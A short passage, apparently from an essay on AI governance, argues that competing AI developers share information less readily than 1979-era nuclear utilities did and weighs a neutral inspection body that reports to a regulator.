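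AI companies also have less reason to help one another than nuclear utilities did. In 1979 most American utilities were regional monopolies, so they lost nothing by showing each other how they ran their reactors, and all of them feared that one more accident would shut down the whole industry. AI developers share some of that fear, but they compete for the same customers and guard their training methods. A neutral body could employ the inspectors, forbid them to take what they learn to a competitor, and report to a regulator. It would still be a poor defence if every company wanted a looser standard, because inspectors applying the industry's own standard would have to accept the change.
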